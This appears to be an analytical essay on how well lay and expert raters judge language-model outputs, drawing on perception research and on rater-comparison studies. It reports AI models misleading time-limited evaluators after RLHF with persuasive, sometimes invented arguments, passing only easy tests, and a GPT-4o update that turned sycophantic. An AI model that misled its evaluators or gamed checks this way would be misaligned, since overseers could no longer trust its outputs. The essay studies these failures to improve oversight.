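The claim about learning is broadly right, but the argument needs something stronger, namely that there is no other way to learn. Goldstone cites experiments in which people got better at telling scribbles apart without any feedback, although giving things different labels usually speeds up learning. Instruction can also replace some practice. Horsey argues that exposure often fails because people are attending to the wrong features, and that someone has to point out the right ones. When Britain needed aircraft spotters in 1940, the enthusiasts who could already identify planes had no idea how they had learned to do it, so the training centres had to work out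 their methods largely by trial and error. For sorting day-old chicks by sex, a page of instructions brought novices close to expert accuracy. (A later section covers this and other training experiments.)

Experience has to be in the right task. Waite and colleagues describe a study that included radiographers, the technicians who take X-rays. The radiographers had spent more than ten years checking images for technical quality, and their eye movements did not differ measurably from those of senior radiologists. Yet trainee radiologists with less than six years' experience were better at diagnosis. The trainees also had medical degrees, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. But it does show that someone can view thousands of images, and look at them much as an expert would, without learning to diagnose patients. A rater who has judged thousands of answers about medicine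 may likewise be unable to tell what is wrong with them.

Raters can judge many cases and still lack practice, if practice requires feedback. The basic procedure for collecting preference pairs doesn't give them correct answers, because the developer doesn't have those answers and is relying on the raters' judgement. Feedback can improve performance quickly, as it did in Milička and colleagues' experiment on spotting AI-written text.

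Specialists have years of feedback from their own work, but most of it concerned things that people had written, so they may have habits that don't suit model outputs. For example, students who misunderstand a topic often write about it clumsily, so a teacher can reasonably learn to treat clear, confident prose as a sign of understanding. A language model can write just as clearly when it is wrong. The teacher would still know the subject better than a lay rater, but would need to stop relying on clear, confident prose as a cue.

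### Three kinds of flaw

The comparison between flaws and bird species is the weakest part of the argument. None of the experiments described so far asked experts to judge writing, and philosophers disagree about whether people perceive meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Learning* recounts a similar dispute about music. Paul Churchland held that someone who knows music theory hears structure in a piece that an untrained listener misses. Jerry Fodor replied that the two might hear the same thing and form different beliefs about it. For rating, the practical question is what a rater who misses a flaw would need to find it, which depends on the flaw.

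#### Flaws visible on the page

Clichés fit the perceptual account best. Someone who reads "a rich tapestry of cultures" for the first time may find it vivid, but by the two-hundredth time they recognize the whole phrase as a single unit. This looks like unitization, and it takes a lot of reading but no subject knowledge and probably no feedback. Stock patterns that span a whole text, such as a closing paragraph that restates the opening, could become familiar in the same way.

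Raters get more practice at spotting phrases that models overuse than at spotting other flaws. Someone who reads model outputs all day will see a model's recurring phrases more often than a novelist who rarely uses a chatbot will. The novelist may know better what a good writer would have written instead, but the paid rater might be quicker to notice that the model always uses a particular phrase.

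Recognising a cliché is also different from minding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes perceptual learning from a change of taste with the example of a contrarian who stops liking a favourite beer after learning that everyone else likes it. The beer may taste the same as before. Similarly, two readers could recognise the same stock phrase and disagree about whether it spoils the paragraph.

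Spotting hollow phrasing sometimes takes expertise and sometimes only careful reading. An outsider might take "Successful companies balance innovation with operational discipline" for advice, but a manager who has had to choose between the two will notice that it recommends nothing. A careful lay reader can notice this too by asking whether anyone would argue the opposite. Lay readers can't use this test on more technical subjects, because they have to understand a sentence before they can tell that it is empty.

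#### Flaws that take knowledge to find

Suppose an answer says that the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War in 1658, when the correct year is 1648. Practice at looking at sentences wouldn't reveal this error, because the right and wrong versions differ by one digit and both look plausible. A rater who doesn't know the date lacks a piece of information, which they can find in an encyclopedia in a minute.

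A historian may well catch the error at a glance, which makes it feel like perception. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, help explain why by endorsing the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition. In his account, something in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. This applies to both the historian and the bird-watcher, but the bird-watcher has also learned to see markings that a novice overlooks. The historian reads the same four digits as the lay rater and catches the error by comparing them with something in memory, which the lay rater can't do.

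Isolated false facts don't form a category that anyone could learn from examples. A rater who saw a hundred wrong dates with corrections would learn those hundred dates, and perhaps become more suspicious in general, but would be no better at recognising the next wrong one.

Raters need knowledge to recognize a mistaken reading of a confidence interval, but the mistake recurs in many wordings with the same structure, so they can learn it as a type. A lay rater sees two similar explanations, much as a novice birdwatcher sees two small brown birds, while a statistician sees that one describes a method and the other a particular interval. Statisticians know what the difference is, and with practice they notice it without deliberately checking.

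The comparison with birds has limits. Tanaka and Taylor mention Murphy and Wright's study of clinical psychologists, in which experts' categories overlapped more than novices' did, and suggest that abstract categories may be organised differently from categories of objects. Experience also did little for the researchers in Hoekstra and colleagues' survey, who accepted the mistaken reading of intervals about as often as first-year students. They had presumably met many intervals, but a researcher can publish a misreading without anyone pointing it out, and nothing in the data will show the mistake.

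When the flaw is a false fact, the argument can be right that a lay rater will miss it but wrong about why. A lay rater will miss the wrong date, but putting that rater through hundreds of practice cases would waste the developer's money. A reference source, or a colleague who knows the period, would help more.

#### Flaws that take checking to find

Some flaws stay hidden even from people who have all the relevant knowledge, until they do some work. A well-known false proof that 2 = 1 shows this in five lines:

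- Let a = b, with neither equal to zero.
- Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
- Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
- Factor both sides: (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b).
- Divide both sides by (a − b): a + b = b. Since a = b, this means 2b = b, so 2 = 1.

Every line looks like ordinary algebra, but the last one is wrong because it divides by a − b, which is zero. Mathematicians have learned to distrust any division by an unknown quantity, which is an example of attention weighting. But even they have to go back to the first line to confirm that a − b is zero, and the same check might take an afternoon in a thirty-page proof.

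Bugs in code are similar. An experienced programmer who sees a function that averages a list of numbers will wonder at once what it does with an empty list. They are unlikely to see at a glance that two functions in different files handle time zones incompatibly. They would have to trace the code or run it to find that, and a programmer with five minutes to compare two model outputs may do neither.

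People often skip a check they could easily have done. Kahneman and Klein use a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, which would make the total $1.20. About half the students at universities such as MIT and Harvard gave that answer. They could all do the addition that would have exposed the error, so a lesson in arithmetic wouldn't have helped. A rater who can test code but doesn't run it has the same problem, and would need more time, better tools or some reason to make the effort.

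Extra time helps only people who know how to use it. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, readers had no time limit and still missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Practice may help experts most by teaching them where to look, since a person who suspects the right line can spend their few minutes on it.

Radiology researchers track readers' eyes and classify each missed abnormality by how long the reader looked at it, a method that could be useful for studying rating. In a search error, the reader never looks at the abnormality. In a recognition error, the reader looks too briefly to take it in (the cutoff is between half a second and a second, depending on the type of image). In a decision error, the reader looks for long enough but dismisses it. A rater can similarly skip the faulty line, read past it, or notice something odd and decide that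 it doesn't matter. Of these three errors, only skipping the line is clearly due to a lack of time.

### Whether rating work can build reliable intuition

Raters who judge quickly have to rely partly on intuition, whatever the flaw. Kahneman had spent years documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions worked well. They expected to disagree, but settled on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what is going on, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn them, normally through plenty of practice with good feedback.

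Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. In research Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers eventually identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Experts who made long-term political forecasts, by contrast, did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, because large-scale history is too complex for anyone to find reliable cues.

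Rating work meets the first condition for some flaws but not others. Stock phrases are visible on the page, and common types of bug leave recognisable traces in code, but a false date may leave no trace. Kahneman and Klein found similar unevenness within professions, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, a programmer may be an expert at rating code for correctness but not for security.

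The second condition is harder to meet, because raters rarely find out whether the answer they preferred was correct. A company could score them on how often they agree with one another, but this would teach them to predict their colleagues. If most of the group favours the fluent answer about confidence intervals, a rater who also favours it will score well and grow more confident. Kahneman and Klein, following Robin Hogarth, use the term "wicked environments" for situations that teach people the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true.

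Preference training could become self-confirming in a milder way. If raters reward confident prose and the developer trains on their labels, the next model will write more confidently, and raters will see more of what they have learned to consider good.

Models also keep changing. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau, who compared professions in which experts do well, such as livestock judging and astronomy, with ones in which they do poorly, such as stockbroking. Stable material was one of the factors that favoured good performance. Radiologists have new machines to learn, but the fractures they look for stay the same. When a rater has learned the habits of one model, its successor may make different mistakes. Goldstone's review gives little reason to expect the skill to carry over, since perceptual learning often fails to transfer to new material or tasks.

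Training on raters' judgements speeds up this change. The model gets less reward when raters notice a flaw, so the flaws they reliably notice should become rarer, and the cues they have learned best are the most likely to disappear. Flaws that raters overlook don't lower the reward, so they can persist.

Knowledge of a subject stays useful longer than knowledge of where a particular model tends to go wrong. Dividing by zero is a mistake whichever model does it, and so is misreading a confidence interval. Mathematicians can keep learning about proofs from mathematics itself, where other people find and point out errors, and can apply that knowledge to each new model. But they need to update their sense of where to look. A model's proofs might once have contained algebra slips, while its newer proofs get all the algebra right but rely on an assumption, stated confidently in one sentence near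 the start, that is the very claim to be proved.

Raters can't judge from their own confidence whether this sense has gone out of date. Kahneman and Klein stress that a correct intuition feels the same as a mistaken one, and that people who can't answer a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. They say genuine experts do have one safeguard, the ability to recognise that a situation is unfamiliar. An expert rater could use this ability on a form that accepts "I can't tell without checking", but a form that only offers a choice between two answers would record a guess.

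## What happened when experts and non-experts judged the same outputs

Research on birds and X-rays gives good reason to expect that non-experts will miss some flaws in model outputs, but it doesn't show how often. To measure that, researchers have to show experts and non-experts the same material. Several did so in 2025 and 2026, and the gaps they found vary widely. Readers with training in creative writing preferred the opposite texts from readers without it. But non-experts who checked one stage of some medical calculations agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other.

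### Literary prose in the style of famous authors

The most detailed comparison is of creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a summary of the content to write. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024, worked from the same instructions. This gave 150 pairs, each with one human and one AI excerpt on the same content.

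Two groups then judged the pairs without knowing who or what had written each excerpt. The trained readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 people with college degrees, recruited online in the US and UK. Readers chose which excerpt was better written overall and which came closer to the author's style and voice. For the second question, they also saw the original passage. Three trained readers and 19 general readers answered each question about each pair.

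Chakrabarty and colleagues report the preferences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The study's odds ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human text. A ratio of 1 means no preference, a higher one favours the AI text, and a lower one favours the human text. Reading the ratio as a simple multiple exaggerates the preference. Someone who picks the AI text 75% of the time picks it three times as often as the human text, but the ratio is 9 because the odds are 3 for the AI text and 1/3 for the human text.

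On writing quality, trained readers chose the AI text about 27% of the time (odds ratio 0.13), while general readers chose it about 57% of the time (odds ratio 1.82).

The groups also differed in how far their members agreed with each other. The study measures this with kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

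On quality, κ was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers, where 0 means they agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. Two trained readers would agree on about 77% of pairs, compared with 61% by chance. Two general readers would agree on about 55%, compared with 51% by chance.

The table gives the results for both questions and for a later round with fine-tuned models. It shows each odds ratio as the share of choices that went to the AI text.

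| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | κ | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Chose AI | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 0.41 | 1.87 | 58% | 0.67 |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 0.08 | 5.42 | 70% | 0.12 |
| Trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 0.58 | 8.16 | 74% | 0.54 |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 0.10 | 16.65 | 80% | 0.26 |

### Why the trained readers changed sides

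For the fine-tuned round, Chakrabarty and colleagues further trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. Both groups now favoured the AI text for both quality and style. The gap between the groups fell from about 30 percentage points to 12 on quality and from 22 to 6 on style.

This reversal makes it unlikely that the trained readers had simply favored human writing, since they now preferred the AI's work to their own colleagues' work. Fine-tuning may not explain the reversal alone, because the researchers also had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts, and they regenerated any that left out required content. The human writers had no time limit, but they did their own editing.

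Clichés explain part of the change. An AI-text detector called Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted round, the more machine-like the detector rated an excerpt, the less likely trained readers were to choose it, while general readers' choices barely changed. To find out what the detector was responding to, the researchers had a language model list possible clichés in each excerpt. Two researchers then checked the list independently, and they kept only the phrases both accepted.

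In the prompted round, the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the trained readers' choices. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, too little to distinguish from zero. Even with two other measured features of style included, clichés accounted for only about a quarter of the link in the prompted round, so most of what the trained readers disliked remains unidentified. The analysis is also correlational. Removing the clichés from the same excerpts and having readers judge them again would be a stronger test.

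### Whether the general readers were blind, misled or of another taste

On quality, general readers preferred the AI text in 57% of 2,850 judgements, too many judgements for chance to explain the preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues call it a "distinct preference pattern rather than mere noise". The preference was weak, however, and general readers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict (κ = 0.08). They may have been guessing on many pairs, or they may have had firm but differing tastes. Finding out which would require the same people to judge the same pairs again.

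Readers' written explanations suggest what attracted them. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compares the explanations of the 28 trained readers with those of 131 lay judges. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and more often pointed to particular lines, the narrator's perspective or what an image contributed. One lay judge complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for very long sentences. Marking the excerpt down for this is a mistake when judging which excerpt sounds more like Wallace, though it is a legitimate preference when judging which is better written.

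The question about style is the better test of sensitivity because readers had the original to compare. General readers split almost evenly between the prompted excerpts and the human ones, while trained readers chose the human one 71% of the time and agreed with each other fairly well. General readers did have some sensitivity to style, since they chose the fine-tuned imitations 80% of the time. They seem to have noticed a strong resemblance but missed, or given little weight to, the differences that mattered to trained readers.

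A preference for readable prose best fits the evidence on how readers judged quality. Some readers may also have been misled, for instance by mistaking a stock phrase for a fresh one. Nobody pointed out the clichés to them and asked whether they still preferred the same excerpt, so we don't know how many would have changed their choice.

Trained readers were also drawn to easy prose. In interviews after the study, one writer worried that they had looked mainly for readability and had perhaps chosen the easier text over the more original one. Differences in effort may also have contributed to the gap. Trained readers earned $75 for ten judgements of quality, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but this doesn't guarantee that the two groups read with equal care.

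Chakrabarty and Dhillon also report that trained and lay judges no longer differed significantly once the AI text came from fine-tuned models. But that result comes from majority verdicts on only 90 pairs per question. With individual judgements from 516 general readers, a gap between the two groups was still clear.

### Empathy in conversations

Judging a reply to someone in distress also involves taste, but it can be broken down into narrower questions. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. People rather than models wrote the supportive replies, but judging them is much like rating a chatbot's reply. The ratings covered 21 questions from four frameworks, including whether the supporter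 asked questions, gave unwanted advice or dismissed the other person's feelings.

Three experts, who all co-wrote the study, each gave 1,050 ratings. Two were senior communication professors, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. For the crowd rating, the researchers averaged the ratings of one to eleven online workers per conversation. They also had three language models answer the same questions.

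The main measure was a weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The table gives the median across the 21 questions. (The paper's discussion section puts the crowd's figure at 0.20, but its detailed results give 0.33.)

| Comparison | Median weighted κ |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the median expert rating | 0.60 |
| Crowd average with the median expert rating | 0.33 |

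Agreement within the groups can also be measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters. The median alpha was 0.55 for the three experts and 0.60 for the three models. One of the datasets had only one crowd rating per conversation, so alpha can't be calculated for the crowd on that dataset.

Gemini's 0.60 doesn't make it a better judge than an expert, because it was compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is a steadier target than one expert's ratings, and its prompt included three examples that experts had scored. Gemini also did badly on one question that matters for finding flaws, which was whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Its agreement with the experts on that question was 0.17, close to the crowd's 0.12, while pairs of experts reached between 0.35 and 0.51.

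Crowd workers tended to err in the same direction, giving higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. One crowd worker agreed, but others thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts judged dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw the reply as validating or understanding, but no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

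Some evidence favours the crowd. In one dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the reply made them feel. On six questions, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median κ of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the people receiving support may both have rated generously, which would raise their agreement even if they hadn't noticed the same things. That is plausible, but the person receiving support has some authority on whether it helped. Experts are better placed to say whether the reply used a particular skill. A developer who wants to know if users feel heard could be misled by relying on experts alone.

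### Support that agrees too readily

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) looked for replies that make someone feel heard but encourage a mistaken view of what happened. It examined GPT-5.6's responses to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. The model answered each post once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the responses more soothing. The friend role also made the model agree more with the user's account of who or what was to blame and offer fewer other ways of seeing the situation, while the therapist role had the opposite effects.

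Clinically trained raters and lay raters both checked responses for this kind of agreement, which the study calls endorsement. A majority vote of lay raters caught 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified, and correctly cleared 86% of the responses without endorsement. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.3 for the lay majority. Lay raters could detect much of the endorsement when asked to look for it, but they were reluctant to report it.

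Lay raters scored the friend's and the therapist's responses as about equally helpful and desirable. A developer who collected only those ratings would learn almost nothing about the difference in endorsement, even though lay raters could often see it.

It is less certain that the endorsement was a flaw. Chi and colleagues argue that it could reinforce a user's grievances, but they studied single responses and didn't measure later effects on users. A user who accuses a landlord of dishonesty may be right, and a friend who agrees would then be giving good support. The clinically trained raters reliably identified the behaviour, but whether it does harm depends on facts that a short post may not contain.

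### Wrong answers under a time limit

Literary quality and empathy have no answer key, so these studies have to use experts as the standard. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used tasks with known answers and had people judge the outputs of small language models before and after RLHF. The study shows how reasonably qualified people perform when they have too little time, though it doesn't compare experts with novices.

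For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, received a passage, a question with two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

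RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct (the false positive rate) rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on reading and from 29.6% to 47.9% on programming. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, but those are percentage points. The relative increase was about 60% in both tasks.

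On the reading task, the evaluators' overall error rate reached 58.5%, so the model's arguments must have been drawing people towards wrong answers. Some of the arguments included invented statistics, and they contradicted themselves less often than the arguments the model gave before RLHF. On the programming task, Wen and colleagues trained the model with a reward for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test that evaluators wrote. One of these programs failed almost three-quarters of the benchmark's own tests.

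In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for this experiment. In the reading task, the program cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at any length. Because the language model often couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify one, sounding persuasive was almost the only way to score well. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems.

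When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy on the reading task from 49% to 72%. They made these changes for only one of the two reward models used in that task, and they didn't repeat the experiment with human evaluators. They report that the original study's first author defended not supplying the full stories by saying that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen them either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

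The criticism doesn't change the finding that people given three minutes accepted more wrong answers from the model after training. It does greatly weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model, because a competent developer would try to give both models the text they need. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't show whether greater expertise would have kept people from accepting more wrong answers.

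### Medicine and law

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the same 90 chatbot answers to medical questions from an online forum. The doctors' ratings clearly separated the three models, with ChatGPT scoring highest for accuracy and completeness. The laypeople rated all three about equally well.

The doctors and laypeople answered different questions, so the results don't simply show that laypeople miss what doctors see. Doctors rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were. The models could differ in accuracy and still be equally easy to understand. The ChatGPT answers that doctors considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to follow, but Gemini's more accurate answers earned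 more trust from laypeople. With only 15 raters, none of these patterns is secure.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) offers a fairer comparison because experts and non-experts made the same judgement, marking whether each step of a model's medical calculation was correct. At one stage, the two groups agreed on 91.3% of judgements, nearly matching the 95.7% agreement between experts. At another, they agreed on only 66.6%, compared with 89.1% between experts. A single figure for how well non-experts check medical calculations would have hidden this difference between stages.

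Non-experts also did well on errors of numerical precision. They agreed with experts on 93.5% of these errors, compared with 79.4% for a language model. Someone who can do arithmetic can check a result's precision without knowing why a doctor needs it.

A reference answer can make legal outputs much easier to judge. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers independently judged GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, using the official answers and the relevant legal documents. Their agreement was κ = 0.88, and according to the paper, they could do this reliably without specialised legal training. No lawyers rated the same answers, so the result doesn't measure a gap between experts and non-experts. Any gap might be small, because the researchers had the official answer and mainly had to decide whether GPT-4o's answer matched it in meaning. A rater with a new legal question and no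 official answer would have a much harder task.

### What predicts a large gap

The gap tends to be large when the feature experts object to also makes the output more attractive. Familiar phrasing is easy to read, agreement feels supportive, and a consistent argument makes a wrong answer more believable. An error of numerical precision doesn't make an output more attractive, which may be one reason non-experts handled it well.

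A reliable reference should narrow the gap between experts and non-experts if raters know how to use it and have enough time. The evaluators in the reading experiment had the whole passage but only three minutes. The general readers judging style could compare each text with the original excerpt, but they still couldn't tell which differences mattered and split almost evenly on the prompted texts.

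What raters are asked also affects what they report. Lay raters detected much of the endorsement in GPT-5.6's responses when asked about it, but their helpfulness ratings didn't reflect it. A more specific question isn't always enough. In Kumar and colleagues' study, agreement among experts on a question only weakly predicted how closely the crowd matched them (the correlation was 0.17). Experts agreed well on the seemingly simple question of whether someone gave practical advice (κ between 0.69 and 0.81), but the crowd's agreement with them was only 0.34.

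These patterns come from comparing studies that differed in many other ways, and no experiment has varied attractiveness, references and questions separately. In the literary study, the same 28 trained readers disagreed sharply with general readers about prompted excerpts but much less about fine-tuned ones, which shows that the gap can change while the readers stay the same. A developer who measures how far lay raters fall short on one model's outputs would need to measure it again when the next model writes differently.

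## The surface features raters use when they cannot judge the substance

A rater who can't tell which of two answers is right still has to choose one. They could guess, but one answer usually has a visible feature that sets it apart, such as greater length, neater layout or a more confident tone. Choosing by such a feature is called cue substitution, because the rater judges a surface cue instead of the quality the developer asked about. People do the same when they pick an unfamiliar restaurant because it is full, and they often get a good meal.

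### When a cue is worth following

A cue is useful to the extent that it goes with quality across the outputs a rater compares. Suppose that the cue and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of ρ, where 1 means they rise together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. A rater who sees random pairs and always picks the output with more of the cue will be right with this probability:

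proportion correct = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

A rater who understands none of the content is right about 65% of the time when ρ is 0.45, and about 86% of the time when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is zero, the rater does no better than guessing, and when it is −0.45, the rater is right only 35% of the time.

In a student's exam answer, length tends to go with quality because a student who knows more has more to write down. A language model can write at length whether or not it has the answer right. If training rewards length, every output may become long, and length will no longer separate good answers from bad ones. It could also become misleading, if the model adds the most padding where it has the least to say. (A later section covers what a reward model learns from such cues.)

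### Judges who had never studied calculus

A mathematics test at Loughborough University shows how well a cue can work when writers have not been trained to display it. In *Peer assessment without assessment criteria*, Jones and Alcock (2014) gave first-year mathematics students 15 minutes and one side of paper to describe the properties of an unusual function of x and y. The function is 0 when x is negative. Otherwise, it is x² if y is zero or more, and −x if y is negative. At x = 1, its value jumps from 1 to −1 as y drops below zero, so it is not continuous there. One student who later judged the scripts complained that at least half of those they read called the function continuous everywhere.

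Three groups judged 168 of the scripts in pairs. The experts were mathematics lecturers and postgraduates, the peers were 193 of the students, and the novices were nine social science postgraduates who had never taken a calculus course. Each group decided which student had shown the better conceptual understanding, without marking criteria. The novices practised by ranking three sample scripts, but nobody taught them the mathematics.

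Software used earlier judgements to choose the most informative pairs to show. Jones and Alcock randomly split the experts into two groups and the peers into two more, then used 1,217 judgements from each of the five groups so that all had the same amount of data. They used a Bradley–Terry-type model to convert each group's choices into a score for every script.

| Judges | Correlation between the two halves of the group | Correlation with the experts' scores | Internal reliability |
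|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.86 | – | 0.93 and 0.89 |
| Peers | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.73 and 0.86 |
| Novices | Not measured | 0.64 | 0.97 |

The novices did better than Jones and Alcock had expected. If the scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.64 means the novices' ranking would put two random scripts in the experts' order about 72% of the time, compared with 78% for the peers' ranking. The peers might have done better if they had been given more than a five-minute demonstration and if their judgements had affected someone's grade. One student reportedly chose the worse script every time to spoil the results.

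To find out how the novices were judging the scripts, Jones and Alcock ranked the scans by file size, a rough stand-in for length. File size correlated 0.45 with both the experts' ranking and the novices'. This supports the idea that novices benefited from length, but file size can't fully explain why the two rankings agreed. If it were their only link, they would correlate at only about 0.20 (0.45 × 0.45). Either the novices picked up other signs of quality, or a better measure of length would have shown a stronger link.

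In interviews, raters who could not judge the substance seemed to rely on presentation. One novice preferred a script for its clear diagrams while admitting, "I don't really understand the maths of it". An expert, by contrast, rejected a script because it wrongly said that the function was continuous at all points. A peer liked the layout of one script but chose the other because its content was more accurate, which suggests that some peers could notice good presentation and still judge on content.

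The novices also had the highest internal reliability of the five groups, at 0.97. Internal reliability estimates how much of the variation in a group's scores reflects consistent differences between scripts rather than noise in the judgements. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, caution that it tends to be higher than the correlation between independent halves of a group, especially when software picks the pairs adaptively, as it did here. The novices' figure is therefore probably too high, but the experts' and peers' figures came from the same system, so the same caution applies to them. A developer who looked only at internal reliability would have chosen the novices, who had never studied calculus, as the best judges.

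### Short answers in identical type

In a later study, *What do mathematicians mean by proof?* (Davies, Alcock and Jones, 2021), the Loughborough researchers removed most of the visual cues. They asked 130 undergraduates and 45 research mathematicians to explain what proof means in 40 words or fewer. The answers varied little in length, and the researchers typeset them identically, so judges saw no handwriting or diagrams. The judges were 29 research mathematicians and ten people who had not studied mathematics beyond age 16.

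This time the non-experts agreed with each other much less. When the researchers repeatedly split each group of judges in half and compared the two halves' scores, the typical correlation was 0.68 for the mathematicians and 0.39 for the non-experts. The mathematicians were also quicker, taking a median of 10.6 seconds per pair, compared with 14.9 for the non-experts. The mathematicians tended to favour answers that described proof as an argument or a chain of reasoning, an idea that appeared in 80% of the mathematicians' own answers but only 21% of the students'.

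The non-experts' scores still correlated 0.54 with the experts', not far below the 0.64 in the calculus study. Their internal reliability was only 0.66, compared with 0.97 in the calculus study. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the method of choosing pairs differed, but these non-experts were much less consistent and agreed with the experts only slightly less.

The two groups of non-experts also seem to have fallen short for different reasons. In the proof study, a standard correction for noise based on the split-half figures raises the correlation from 0.54 to about 0.80. The judgments those non-experts shared were apparently close to the mathematicians' own, and pooling more non-experts would probably have helped. In the calculus study, the novices already agreed with each other so well that adding more would have made little difference. Most of their remaining disagreement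 with the experts came from errors the novices shared.

*The validity of comparative judgement* (Jones and Inglis, 2023) summarises their group's research and describes the non-experts' judgements in both studies as unreliable. That description fits the proof study better than the calculus one. The paper also reports that, across four studies, peers' judgements tended to be closer to the experts' than non-experts' judgements were.

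Novices can do very well when the visible features are part of what they are judging. *Is CJ a valid, reliable form of L2 writing assessment* describes a 2020 study by Sims and colleagues in which undergraduates and trained raters both reached a reliability of about 0.90 on 60 essays by learners of English. The undergraduates were studying to teach English, so they had some relevant background, and anyone fluent in English can see many of a learner's mistakes. However, *Comparative judgement for L2 writing assessment* describes the wider research on novice judges as inconclusive. Surface cues can also influence experts. In another study reviewed in the first paper, judges paid attention mostly to relevant features, but handwriting somewhat influenced their decisions.

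### The GPT-4o update

Chatbots can learn from the reactions of the people who judge them, whereas no student had practised writing scripts that would appeal to social scientists. OpenAI trained the April 2025 update of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the cue in that case was agreement with the user. Agreement often goes with a good reply, because users are often right, but the clicks can favour an agreeable reply even when the user is wrong.

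OpenAI believes the update weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the company's automated tests of behaviour and its A/B test with a small number of users generally looked good. In the A/B test, OpenAI tracked measures such as ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

The testers who said the behaviour "felt" slightly off were experienced model designers. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, very well, but they weren't necessarily experts in the subjects people asked the model about. They may also have been better placed to see the problem, because a tester who tries many prompts might notice that the model praises every business plan, while someone who asks about a single plan can't tell whether it would have praised any plan.

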